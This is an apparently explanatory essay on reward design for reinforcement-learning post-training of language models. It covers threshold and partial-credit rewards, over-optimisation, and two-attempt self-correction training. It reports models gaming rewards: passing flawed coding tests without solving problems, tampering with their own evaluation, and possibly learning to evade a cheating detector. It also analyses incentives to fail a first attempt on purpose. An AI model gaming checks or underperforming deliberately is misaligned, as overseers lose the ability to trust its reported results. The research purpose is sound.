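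On three mathematics benchmarks, Reinforce-Rej matched GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.4% with Reinforce-Rej, 56.3% with GRPO and 53.9% with the unfiltered method. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 28.5%, 28.4% and 24.2%, respectively. In further tests on the smaller model, removing the all-wrong groups produced most of the gain, while removing only the all-correct groups had little effect.

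Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it ignores groups in which every answer is wrong. One of their tests casts some doubt on this. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every answer in such a group a weight of zero, but adding only that step to the plain method did not raise the reward.

Filtering also affects which tasks a model learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises *DAPO* for sampling the same number of answers to every prompt, which it says makes the filter discard most hard prompts and concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers, so that a hard prompt gets more chances to produce a success. The first success takes an average of 100 attempts at a pass rate of 1%, compared with two at 50%.

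Other methods deliberately choose tasks of medium difficulty. *ExGRPO* (2025), which reuses a model's earlier answers, favours questions with a medium success rate. For graded rewards, it replaces the success rate with the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. It favours questions with a moderate spread, because a very large spread may be noise.

A task's difficulty is hard to measure. A task with a true pass rate of 5% yields no passes in eight attempts about two times in three. Xiong and colleagues note that developers commonly remove very easy and very hard prompts once, before training starts. This takes little compute, but a task removed because it looked impossible stays out of training even if the model later becomes able to solve it. Checking difficulty again during training avoids this but requires more samples.

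### What partial credit adds

Partial credit can give a signal even when every answer fails. If four programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them zero, while rewarding the share of tests passed gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage doesn't reflect how large a difference in reward is. Suppose three programs pass 40 of 100 tests and a fourth passes 41. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had passed every test and the others had passed none. In a group without a correct answer, a trivial difference in partial credit can therefore produce a full-sized update.

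In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a binary reward fails. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model had to match parts of the claim to the source, reason step by step, and give a verdict with its confidence. If it rejected the claim, it also had to name an error and suggest a fix. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of its outputs were not in a readable format.

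A binary reward gave 1 for the correct verdict. The graded reward put 70% of its main weight on format, matching and reasoning, and 30% on the verdict and error diagnosis, with a small adjustment for confidence. The two rewards rank typical outputs differently.

| Output | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, good reasoning | about 1.13 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, good reasoning | about 0.63 | 0 |
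| Correct verdict, poor reasoning | about 0.28 | 1 |
| Unreadable output | 0 | 0 |

Both runs used groups of eight and lasted 350 steps. The main test had 1,590 claims and was scored with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100. The graded reward raised the model's F1 from 64.9 to 69.0 and made every output readable. With the binary reward, F1 stayed below 65 and about 28% of outputs remained unreadable.

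Yuan and colleagues attribute the vanishing gradient to most answers earning zero, which they say shrank the advantages. Their figures fit this poorly. About 37% of answers earned the binary reward at the start, and if every claim had that pass rate, only 2.5% of groups of eight would have no signal. In a group with two passes, the GRPO formula gives advantages of about 1.7 for the passing answers and −0.6 for the others. Yuan and colleagues report that the highest advantage fell to 0.04, but a passing answer in any mixed group of eight gets at least 0.35. Their figure could be an average over many groups, nearly all without a signal. That could happen if the model almost always gave the same verdict on a given claim, but then the cause would be a lack of variety in its answers rather than a low pass rate.

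The graded reward also relied on loose checks. The matching score gave credit for filling in the required fields with text of a suitable length, without checking whether the quoted passages supported the claim. The reasoning score mostly checked for a valid judgment, an explanation of at least ten characters and some cited evidence. The rise in F1 is therefore better evidence of learning than the near-perfect matching and reasoning scores.

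The diagnosis score also favored reporting errors. On an unsupported claim, naming any of six error types and suggesting a fix earned full marks, even if the type was wrong. On a supported claim, naming an error earned 0.3. With equal numbers of each kind of claim, a model that always reports an error averages 0.65 on this component, and one that never does averages 0.5. After training, the model rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%.

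Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, found the opposite ranking after training a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hard reward gave 1 for the correct answer, plus a small bonus for format. The continuous reward combined closeness to the correct number, the probability the model assigned to its own text, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Accuracy was 40% with the hard reward, 28% with the continuous one, and 33% with each of two mixtures that shifted from one reward to the other during training.

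This is weak evidence, because each reward had one run of 200 steps and the test had 100 problems, which gives the 12-point gap a standard error of nearly 7 points. Agrawal and colleagues' smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71% on GSM8K after ordinary GRPO, so something other than the reward may have lowered the scores in all four of Sahoo's runs. Sahoo claims in the abstract that the mixtures trained faster and more steadily than either pure reward, but the paper's results don't support this. Verma (2026) warns about such small tests in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, with an example from another project in which the ranking of results on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

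Clay and colleagues produced the largest gain from partial credit, on a single AIME problem. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved it 3.9% of the time before training. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. They then had another language model judge the solutions and give increasing credit for five intermediate results. The success rate rose to 92.2%, and the model found valid solutions that differed from their own. This shows how much accurate partial credit can help on one problem, but they built the judge for that problem and tested the model on it, so a developer can't infer the likely gain across thousands of tasks.

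In programming, the share of tests passed is a much rougher guide, and rewarding it brought no clear gain in final accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison. Cho and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards for models that revise their own programs.

### Higher scores without more correct answers

A graded reward can rise without the model giving more correct answers. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of their model that they had first taught to avoid the correct answer to the AIME problem. With partial credit, this version learned the intermediate steps and its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer in 128 test attempts.

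A similar problem arose with the film quotation. The graded reward depended on how many single-character changes would turn the output into the quotation. With this reward, the model that started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the exact-match reward. But models that already produced the quotation fairly often ended up with fewer exact matches than under the threshold reward. A near miss earns almost as much reward as a perfect copy, so training does little to correct the last few characters.

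The danger grows when a learned model grades the answers. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and multiplied its step scores to get one reward for the whole answer. After training on this reward alone, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 14.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 39.8% after training with the verifier. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 61.0% with the process reward and 61.7% with the verifier.

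On a set of especially hard problems, the process model's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. The answers followed a neat step-by-step format, but their reasoning contained mistakes. The process model used in training gave them an average score of 0.51, while a different process model gave them only 0.03, which suggests that the policy had learned to produce the kind of answer the first model scored highly.

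Search agents, which look up information before answering a question, offer a simpler case. Developers may score their answers with another form of F1, which measures the overlap in words between the answer and a reference. The answer "President Lincoln" scores 0.5 against the reference "Abraham Lincoln" because half the words in each appear in the other. An agent that answers 30% of questions exactly and averages 0.29 on the rest has an overall F1 of about 0.50. So does one that answers 20% exactly and averages 0.375 on the rest. If training moves an agent from the first pattern to the second, the reward curve stays flat even though the agent gives a third fewer exact answers.

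Verma reports that a search agent trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one trained on a reward with several components did not. In another example from the book, a reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A model can still game the sum of several components, so Verma made the other components depend on whether the answer was correct.

### When to use a threshold

A fixed threshold is usually the safer choice when a model already passes a fair share of its tasks and the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. At a pass rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight attempts provide a signal, and at 20% the figure is 83%. Partial credit then adds less, and every extra reward component gives the model something else to exploit.

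Training with a fixed threshold stalls when successes are too rare, and developers can check for this beforehand. If a model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, its pass rate is probably below 3%. At 3%, all eight attempts fail in 78% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no signal. But the pass rate alone doesn't determine whether training will stall. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, a model that started at 3.5% learned the quotation almost perfectly, while one that started at 3.9% on the mathematics problem stalled near 10%.

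When training with a fixed threshold stalls, partial credit is worth trying if the model can earn it only through real progress towards a solution. Developers can also limit when it applies, as Agrawal and colleagues do by using the process model only for groups in which every answer fails and the verifier alone for mixed groups. Adding this rule to the multiplied step scores raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 14.2% to 39.6%. Their full method, which also scores each step by the quality of what follows it, reached 41.6%, but a variant of GRPO that used only the verifier reached 44.4%. On the especially hard problems, even the full method produced correct answers less than 2% of the time.

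Developers can also lower the threshold, for instance to a percentile of the model's own recent scores. Or they can raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model on worked examples. Clay and colleagues did this for their AIME problem and lifted the starting rate from 3.9% to 26.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 85.9% with the threshold reward and 86.7% with partial credit, a difference of one answer in 128.

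## Fixed thresholds: effort above the standard, and false passes

Once a model usually passes a task, a threshold reward doesn't directly train it to write better answers, because every passing answer earns the same reward. It still trains the model slightly to pass more reliably. What the model learns at this stage depends on what else the training rewards and whether the passing answers are correct.

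### Quality above the standard

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for every essay that scores at least 70 out of 100, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If its average is 75, it passes 84% of the time. An average of 80 raises this to 97.7%, and an average of 85 to 99.9%. The threshold therefore indirectly rewards some quality above 70, because a higher average makes it less likely that an essay will fall below 70 by chance. This benefit soon becomes negligible, since raising the average from 85 to 95 adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the pass rate. The model can also pass more often by becoming more consistent. With an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 2.5, it passes 97.7% of the time.

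Under a threshold reward, training favours common passing answers over better but rarer ones. Shang and colleagues derive how fast policy-gradient training raises each answer's logit, the number the model converts into a probability. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the rate is the answer's probability times its advantage. Under a threshold reward, every passing answer has the same advantage, $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of passing. If a model gives an adequate answer 40% of the time, an excellent one 10% of the time and a failing one otherwise, the adequate answer's logit rises four times as fast as the excellent one's, so the adequate answer makes up a growing share of the passes.

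A competing pressure, such as a penalty for length, can push quality down towards the standard. Developers often subtract a small length penalty from the reward because long answers cost more to generate. In the made-up example below, longer answers pass more often, and the last three columns give the average reward.

| Length in words | Pass rate | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 per 100 words | Penalty of 0.03 per 100 words |
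|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.830 |
| 600 | 99% | 0.990 | 0.930 | 0.810 |
| 800 | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.759 |

Without a penalty, the longest answers earn the highest reward. With the smaller penalty, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the reward, but the extra length subtracts 0.02, so the reward is highest at 600 words. With the larger penalty, it is highest at 400 words. These results would be the same even if the extra words made the answers clearer or more thorough, because the threshold reward doesn't count those improvements.

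Group-relative training can make this pressure stronger than the designer intended, because dividing by the standard deviation lets even a tiny penalty produce a full-sized update. When 99% of answers pass, 92% of groups of eight contain only passes, and in those groups the length penalty alone determines which answers become more likely.

### Satisficers and maximisers

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. A threshold reward might train satisficers, which would be attractive if pursuing a goal without limit is dangerous. However, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficers may offer little protection against that danger.

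His satisficer aims only for a set level of expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Suppose the agent can also rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge yields at least as much expected utility as leaving the satisficer in charge. The agent can therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. When the work is complicated and rewriting is simple, this may be the easiest way to do so.

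A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, below its target. A maximiser would wait for the 10, for an expected total of 9, so the satisficer would need to rewrite itself before the toss. Others replied that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong accepted the point but took it to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser.

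A model that maximises a threshold reward differs from Armstrong's satisficer. As another commenter observed, an agent whose utility is 1 above some level and 0 below it is an ordinary maximiser of that utility. Offered 20 paperclips for certain or a 90% chance of an astronomical number, it takes the 20 because they are sure to pass. Armstrong's satisficer has no preference, since both options have an expected value above 9. In the game show, an agent that needs at least 9 paperclips to pass has a 50% chance of passing whichever prize it plans to take, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

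But the threshold maximiser also always has an incentive to keep working. Raising its chance of passing from 99.9% to 99.99% would still add 0.0009 to its expected reward. Armstrong mentions that an agent with a bounded utility may obsessively count the paperclips it already has. A coding agent might similarly keep rechecking a finished program, unless the reward penalises time or length.

The usual reply is that training pushes a model only weakly in this direction, because the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and shrinks as the pass rate approaches 1. In the previous section's simple model, where one adjustable number controls the pass rate, plain policy-gradient training takes about eight times as long to go from 99% to 99.9% as from 50% to 99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes about ten times as long as going from 99% to 99.9%. Dividing by the standard deviation in large groups reduces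 this slowdown, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes only about twice as long as going from 50% to 99%.

This reply is about how fast training changes a model, whereas Armstrong's argument is about what an agent chooses once it has a goal. A model may learn to check its work repeatedly while it is passing half its tasks, then keep the habit on tasks it has mastered. A model that plans ahead and has passing as its goal could also choose a 99.9% chance of passing over a 99% chance without any further training. The fading gradient is therefore reassuring if training produces only habits that earned reward, but much less so if it produces an agent that pursues the reward itself.

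Some later research avoids maximisation altogether. In *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, the agent's goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short.

### When a higher score stops helping

Capping the reward at a standard is more useful when the score is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Suppose a scorer slightly overvalues long answers. Early in training, a model can raise its score by correcting mistakes, which also helps the reader. Once it has corrected all the mistakes it can, it can score higher only by padding, which makes the answers worse. If the reward stops rising at this point, the model gains nothing by padding.

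Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem in a synthetic setting, where a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy. Pushing the proxy score too high could lower the gold score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats such over-optimisation as a central concern. It advises developers to check a finished system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts, because a high reward-model score isn't enough.

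Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, made the stopping point part of the training objective. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose at first, then fell after a turning point they called the proxy point. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points, because the scores were correlated.

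Their method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while requiring each score to reach its proxy point:

$$\max_\pi \; v_{\text{KL}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \text{ for each score } i$$

Here $v_{\text{KL}}$ is higher when the model's probabilities stay closer to the original ones, $v_i$ is the model's average on score $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the proxy point. The algorithm gives each score an adjustable weight, which rises while the score is below its target and falls while it is above. Another version requires each score to equal its target, so the weight can turn negative and push the score back down when it is too high.

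Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to pick the best weights for PPO, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The version with exact targets did slightly better by the end, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its proxy point in the other version. A third version, which maximised the scores under a ceiling, did worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

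They also tried setting the targets 10% too low and 10% too high. With the low targets, the model progressed faster at first, because it met them early and training could then focus on keeping it close to the original, but its evaluation score levelled off lower. This is direct evidence that a competing pressure takes over once a model meets its standard. With the high targets, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and evaluation results were also worse.

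A standard therefore protects against over-optimisation only if it is set at roughly the right level, and finding that level requires some access to the true measure of quality. These targets apply to averages, so a very good reply can offset a poor one, which a threshold on each answer would not allow. The experiment was small and is now old. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model built from a language model, again using a gold model to locate the proxy point.

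### Rewards that level off

A reward can also level off gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed such a reward, called Preference As Reward or PAR. A learned reward model gives the new answer a score $r$ and a reference answer to the same prompt a score $r_{\text{ref}}$. The training reward is

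$$R = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. Beating it by 1 point earns 0.73, by 2 points 0.88, by 4 points 0.98 and by 6 points 0.998. The first point above the reference thus adds 0.23, while the fifth adds about 0.01.

This formula combines an improvement reward with a saturating one. The difference $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ measures improvement over a reference level, and the sigmoid limits how much large improvements can earn. Because the starting model writes the reference answers, subtracting their score without the sigmoid would only act as a baseline. With the sigmoid, the reference level also determines where the reward is steep and where it flattens. The slope is $R(1-R)$, the same expression that describes the fading gradient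 of a threshold. Multiplying the difference by a large number before applying the sigmoid would turn the reward into a threshold at the reference answer's level.

Under the usual model of preferences, the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Fu and colleagues prove that using this probability directly gives the same average gradient as randomly drawing a win with that probability and a loss otherwise, but the gradient varies less.

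They trained Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using PPO, and compared PAR with an unmodified reward and seven other remedies. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers against those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The last column uses the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

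| Reward | End of one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Minmax: rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| WARM: averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| LSC: logarithm of a sigmoid, with a high reference score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Meanstd: rescales by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
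| Clip: limits scores to a band around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| ODIN: separates length from quality | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg: discourages extreme scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |

With the unmodified reward, the model collapsed and answered a request for slides about computer chips in aerospace with a string of ornate nonsense. PAR prevented this, but its lead over Minmax was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, which is less than the five or more claimed in the abstract. The best checkpoints were all about equally good, but PAR kept the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. When Fu and colleagues trained for two passes, PAR held up while Minmax and WARM declined.

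Other tests support the idea that very high scores were the problem. Several of the failing runs began to deteriorate when the reward-model score reached about 6. Capping the reward reduced the damage, as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. DeepSeek-V3's judgments agreed well with the reward model's estimated preferences up to about 0.8 (equivalent to beating the reference by 1.4 points) but diverged above that. The sigmoid worked much worse without a reference answer, though one reference answer worked about as well as ten.

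The benefit may also come from keeping PPO stable. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards destabilise the network PPO uses to predict rewards. With group-relative training, which doesn't use that network, they saw no reward hacking even with an unmodified reward, and PAR was only slightly better. The large differences in the table may therefore reflect PPO's instability as much as the value of a reward that levels off.

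### Wrong answers that pass

Limiting the reward for high scores does little when a wrong answer can earn full marks. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that works only on the test inputs earns as much as a real solution. If a model writes such a program 8% of the time and a real solution 2% of the time, then by Shang and colleagues' formula, training reinforces the special-cased program four times as strongly. On hard tasks, cheating may well be more common than success at the start of training.

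Partial credit doesn't remove this problem. A program that games all ten tests earns full marks with or without it. One that games six earns 0.6 with partial credit and nothing with all-or-nothing scoring, so the threshold at least doesn't reward an incomplete exploit. An improvement reward based on the same tests would reward each additional test the program games.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong answers pass coding tests. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and every task comes with a reference repair. Rajan asked language models to write repairs that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared each repair's behavior with the reference's. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three attempts at the whole set. Some differences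 appeared only on unusual inputs. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when Rajan counted only cases mentioned in the task description.

These figures measure what a determined attacker can find. For a closer view of training, Rajan examined recorded attempts that other developers had used to train a coding model. The developers had kept only attempts that passed their tests, so the tests acted as a threshold reward. Of 873 attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the task description, though many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A language model judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong, and two further reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. The figure was 5.4% in another training set, and no person checked the labels.

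The rate can be much higher after reinforcement learning on flawed tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an artificial environment where they could cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The highest cheating rate after training was 41% of the programs that passed the visible tests, for a 7-billion-parameter model. Including failed programs would make a weak model look honest merely because it rarely passes.

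In another experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medium and hard programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let a program interfere with its own evaluation. They didn't tell the model about the flaw, and before training the model exploited it or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps of group-relative training, exploits outnumbered correct answers in every run. In the final evaluation, the model cheated 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for a model trained without the flaw.

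### Penalties, screening and better tests

The same researchers tried two remedies that rely on a detector to flag cheating. One subtracts a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program, and the other, screening, leaves flagged answers out of the update. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than the one trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. Screening probably worked less well because some programs that were correct but also tampered with the evaluation stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce tampering.

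Real detectors make mistakes. With penalties from a detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating took over in one of three runs and averaged 15%. A little arithmetic shows why. A correct program earned 3.5, including 0.5 for proper formatting, and an honest failure usually earned just the 0.5. If the detector catches nine cheating programs in ten, cheating earns an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

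This is still more than an honest failure earns, so cheating remains worthwhile on problems the model can rarely solve. A larger penalty would remove the advantage, but it would also make false accusations more harmful.

A language model used as the detector was right only about half the time during training, although it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on the detector still held cheating down, but screening with it failed in two of three runs. Both methods made the trained model worse at programming because the detector flagged so many honest answers. In one failed run, the trained model's answers grew unusually long. The detector was less accurate on long answers, so the model may have learned to evade it.

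Better tests can prevent false passes, but they are hard to write. Rajan asked a language model for new tests that would catch wrong repairs, and 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the reference repair. Such tests can be filtered out by running each new test on both programs and keeping it only if the reference passes and the wrong repair fails. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in one training set. Asking a language model whether a test would work was a poor substitute for running it. Among tests that the reference passed, Rajan could check 42 cases where the model had said the test would catch the wrong repair, and the model was wrong in 16 of them.

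Stricter tests can also reject good work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model trained on such tests would lose reward for some correct solutions.

It is less clear how much the trained model benefits from better tests. Rajan's audit includes no training experiment, but it cites one project that strengthened its tests and reported gains from training on them. It also cites a preregistered experiment on simple Python problems, which examined whether leaky tests harm group-relative training and found a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. Gaps in the tests may do little damage when the model rarely finds them, or when solving the problem is easier than exploiting them.

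None of this evidence shows that the threshold itself caused the cheating. The comparison with and without the flaw shows that the flaw caused the cheating, but both runs rewarded correctness in the same way. The 4-billion-parameter model's exploit would also have earned full marks under partial credit, and a large improvement reward if it replaced a failed attempt. To find out whether thresholds make cheating more or less likely, researchers would have to train the same model on the same flawed tests and change only the reward rule.

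## Paying a model to improve its own first answer

In two-attempt training, a model answers a problem, is told to look for mistakes, and answers again. If the two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, researchers can reward only the final score, $r_2$, or add a reward for improvement, based on $r_2 - r_1$. They can compare these options directly by keeping the model and problems the same and changing only the reward.

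The aim is to train a model to find and fix its own mistakes, even when nobody is there to check its work. But improvement is measured against the first answer, which the model controls, so rewarding improvement can change which behavior is optimal.

### Why models repeat themselves

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Whether or not the first answer was right, a prompt then warned that the solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Before training, the model got 52.6% of problems right on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

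From this starting point, the easiest way for the model to get more reward for second answers is to stop revising. If it had repeated every first answer, its second-attempt accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.6%. Learning to correct mistakes is harder, because the model has to fix more answers than it spoils before revising beats repeating. Once it mostly repeats itself, training rarely samples a successful correction to reinforce. The model can still get more reward by writing better first answers and copying them.

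Kumar and colleagues observed this when they rewarded only the second answer. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon left most of its answers unchanged. They point out that correcting a poor first answer and repeating a good one can earn the same reward on the training problems. The reward therefore doesn't favour learning to correct, even though that would help on new problems.

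Training on examples of corrections didn't solve the problem either. When the examples were the model's own successful corrections, it scored 55.4% on its first attempt and 41.2% on its second, so it still changed many right answers to wrong ones. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones gave 52.4% and then 54.2%. Adding pairs in which both answers were right made that model too cautious, and it scored 55.0% on both attempts without fixing or spoiling a single answer. The model also became better at fixing the mistakes in its training examples, which came from the original model, but worse at fixing the mistakes it made itself.

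### A bonus for correcting mistakes

The method that Kumar and colleagues propose, SCoRe, trains in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while a strong KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, keeps first answers close to that model's. In the second stage, each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second answer also earns a bonus:

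$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10, so correcting a wrong answer adds 10 to the second answer's reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 10, and leaving correctness unchanged adds nothing.

With the bonus, the model scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Without it, the scores were 60.0% and 62.6%, so the bonus added 1.8 points to final accuracy, or nine problems in a test of 500. Skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy more than removing the bonus did, with scores of 59.2% and 61.4%. A model trained only to answer once had the best first answers, at 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% when asked to revise them.

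Most of SCoRe's gain on MATH came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model did this on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after, while the share on which it fixed a mistake rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. There were fewer mistakes to fix after training, however, and the model fixed 14.5% of them, up from just under 10%.

The results were stronger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval. Before training, the model passed 53.7% of the problems on the first attempt and 56.7% on the second. After training, it passed 52.4% on the first and 64.6% on the second. Here the model did learn to fix more of its mistakes, correcting them on 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9%.

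### Which attempt receives the bonus

SCoRe's bonus could easily have taught the model to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. The table shows the rewards with $\alpha = 10$. The last column shows the total that each attempt would receive if training added all the rewards together.

| First answer, second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
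| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

With a shared total of $r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$, while two right answers earn 2, so the wrong-then-right sequence earns more whenever $\alpha$ is above 1. At $\alpha = 10$, a model that could get both answers right would earn more on average by starting with a wrong one, as long as it then corrected itself more than 18% of the time.

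SCoRe avoids this by training each attempt only on its immediate reward, as Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix. This implies that the bonus affects only the words of the second answer, while the first answer gets a reward of 1 for being right, whatever the second answer is.

Separating the rewards also changes what the bonus does. The second answer's reward is $11r_2 - 10r_1$, but $r_1$ is already fixed when the model writes that answer, so subtracting $10r_1$ acts as a baseline and the expected gradient is the same as for $11r_2$. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as giving the second answer 11 times as much weight. Because both attempts use the same parameters, this makes the second answer count for more relative to the first answer and to the KL penalty.

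Subtracting $r_1$ can also make training less noisy. A copied answer earns 1 or 0 with the bonus, but would earn 11 or 0 if the designer multiplied $r_2$ by 11 instead. With the bonus, the largest rewards and penalties go to answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Comparing runs with and without the bonus can't isolate the effect of subtracting $r_1$, because removing the bonus also reduced the second answer's weight from 11 to 1. A run that rewarded the second answer with $11r_2$ would show whether the subtraction helps.

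Kumar and colleagues also tried letting the first answer share in later rewards. They counted 80% of the second answer's reward towards the first and used $\alpha = 1$. The model again stopped correcting itself. In this version the first answer's total is

$$r_1 + 0.8\,[r_2 + (r_2 - r_1)] = 0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$$

The weight on $r_1$ is still positive, so failing first doesn't pay. With $\alpha = 10$ it would have been −7.

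Cho and colleagues describe SCoRe's strong KL penalty as a guard against deliberately poor first answers. The penalty would discourage such answers, but Kumar and colleagues give a different reason for it. They wanted first answers to stay the same while second answers improved, so that the model would learn to treat the two attempts differently. The strong penalty also applies only in the first stage, before the bonus is introduced. For mathematics, its coefficient was 0.1, ten times that of the ordinary penalty that remains in the second stage. In the second stage, the main protection against deliberate failure is that the first answer doesn't receive the bonus.

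### One reward for both answers

CoCoS, the method of Cho and colleagues, applies a single reward to both attempts:

$$R = \gamma\,r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - (1 - \gamma)\,r_1$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much the first answer counts, and each level is the share of tests a program passes. The table gives the reward for programs that pass either every test or none.

| First program, second program | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
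|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0$, the model is rewarded only for improvement, and Cho and colleagues found that training often increased the reward by making the first program worse. At $\gamma = 1$, only the final program counts, and the model failed to learn self-correction. At $\gamma = 2$, both programs earn full credit, but training was unstable. They suggest that the algorithm could no longer determine which program had earned the reward.

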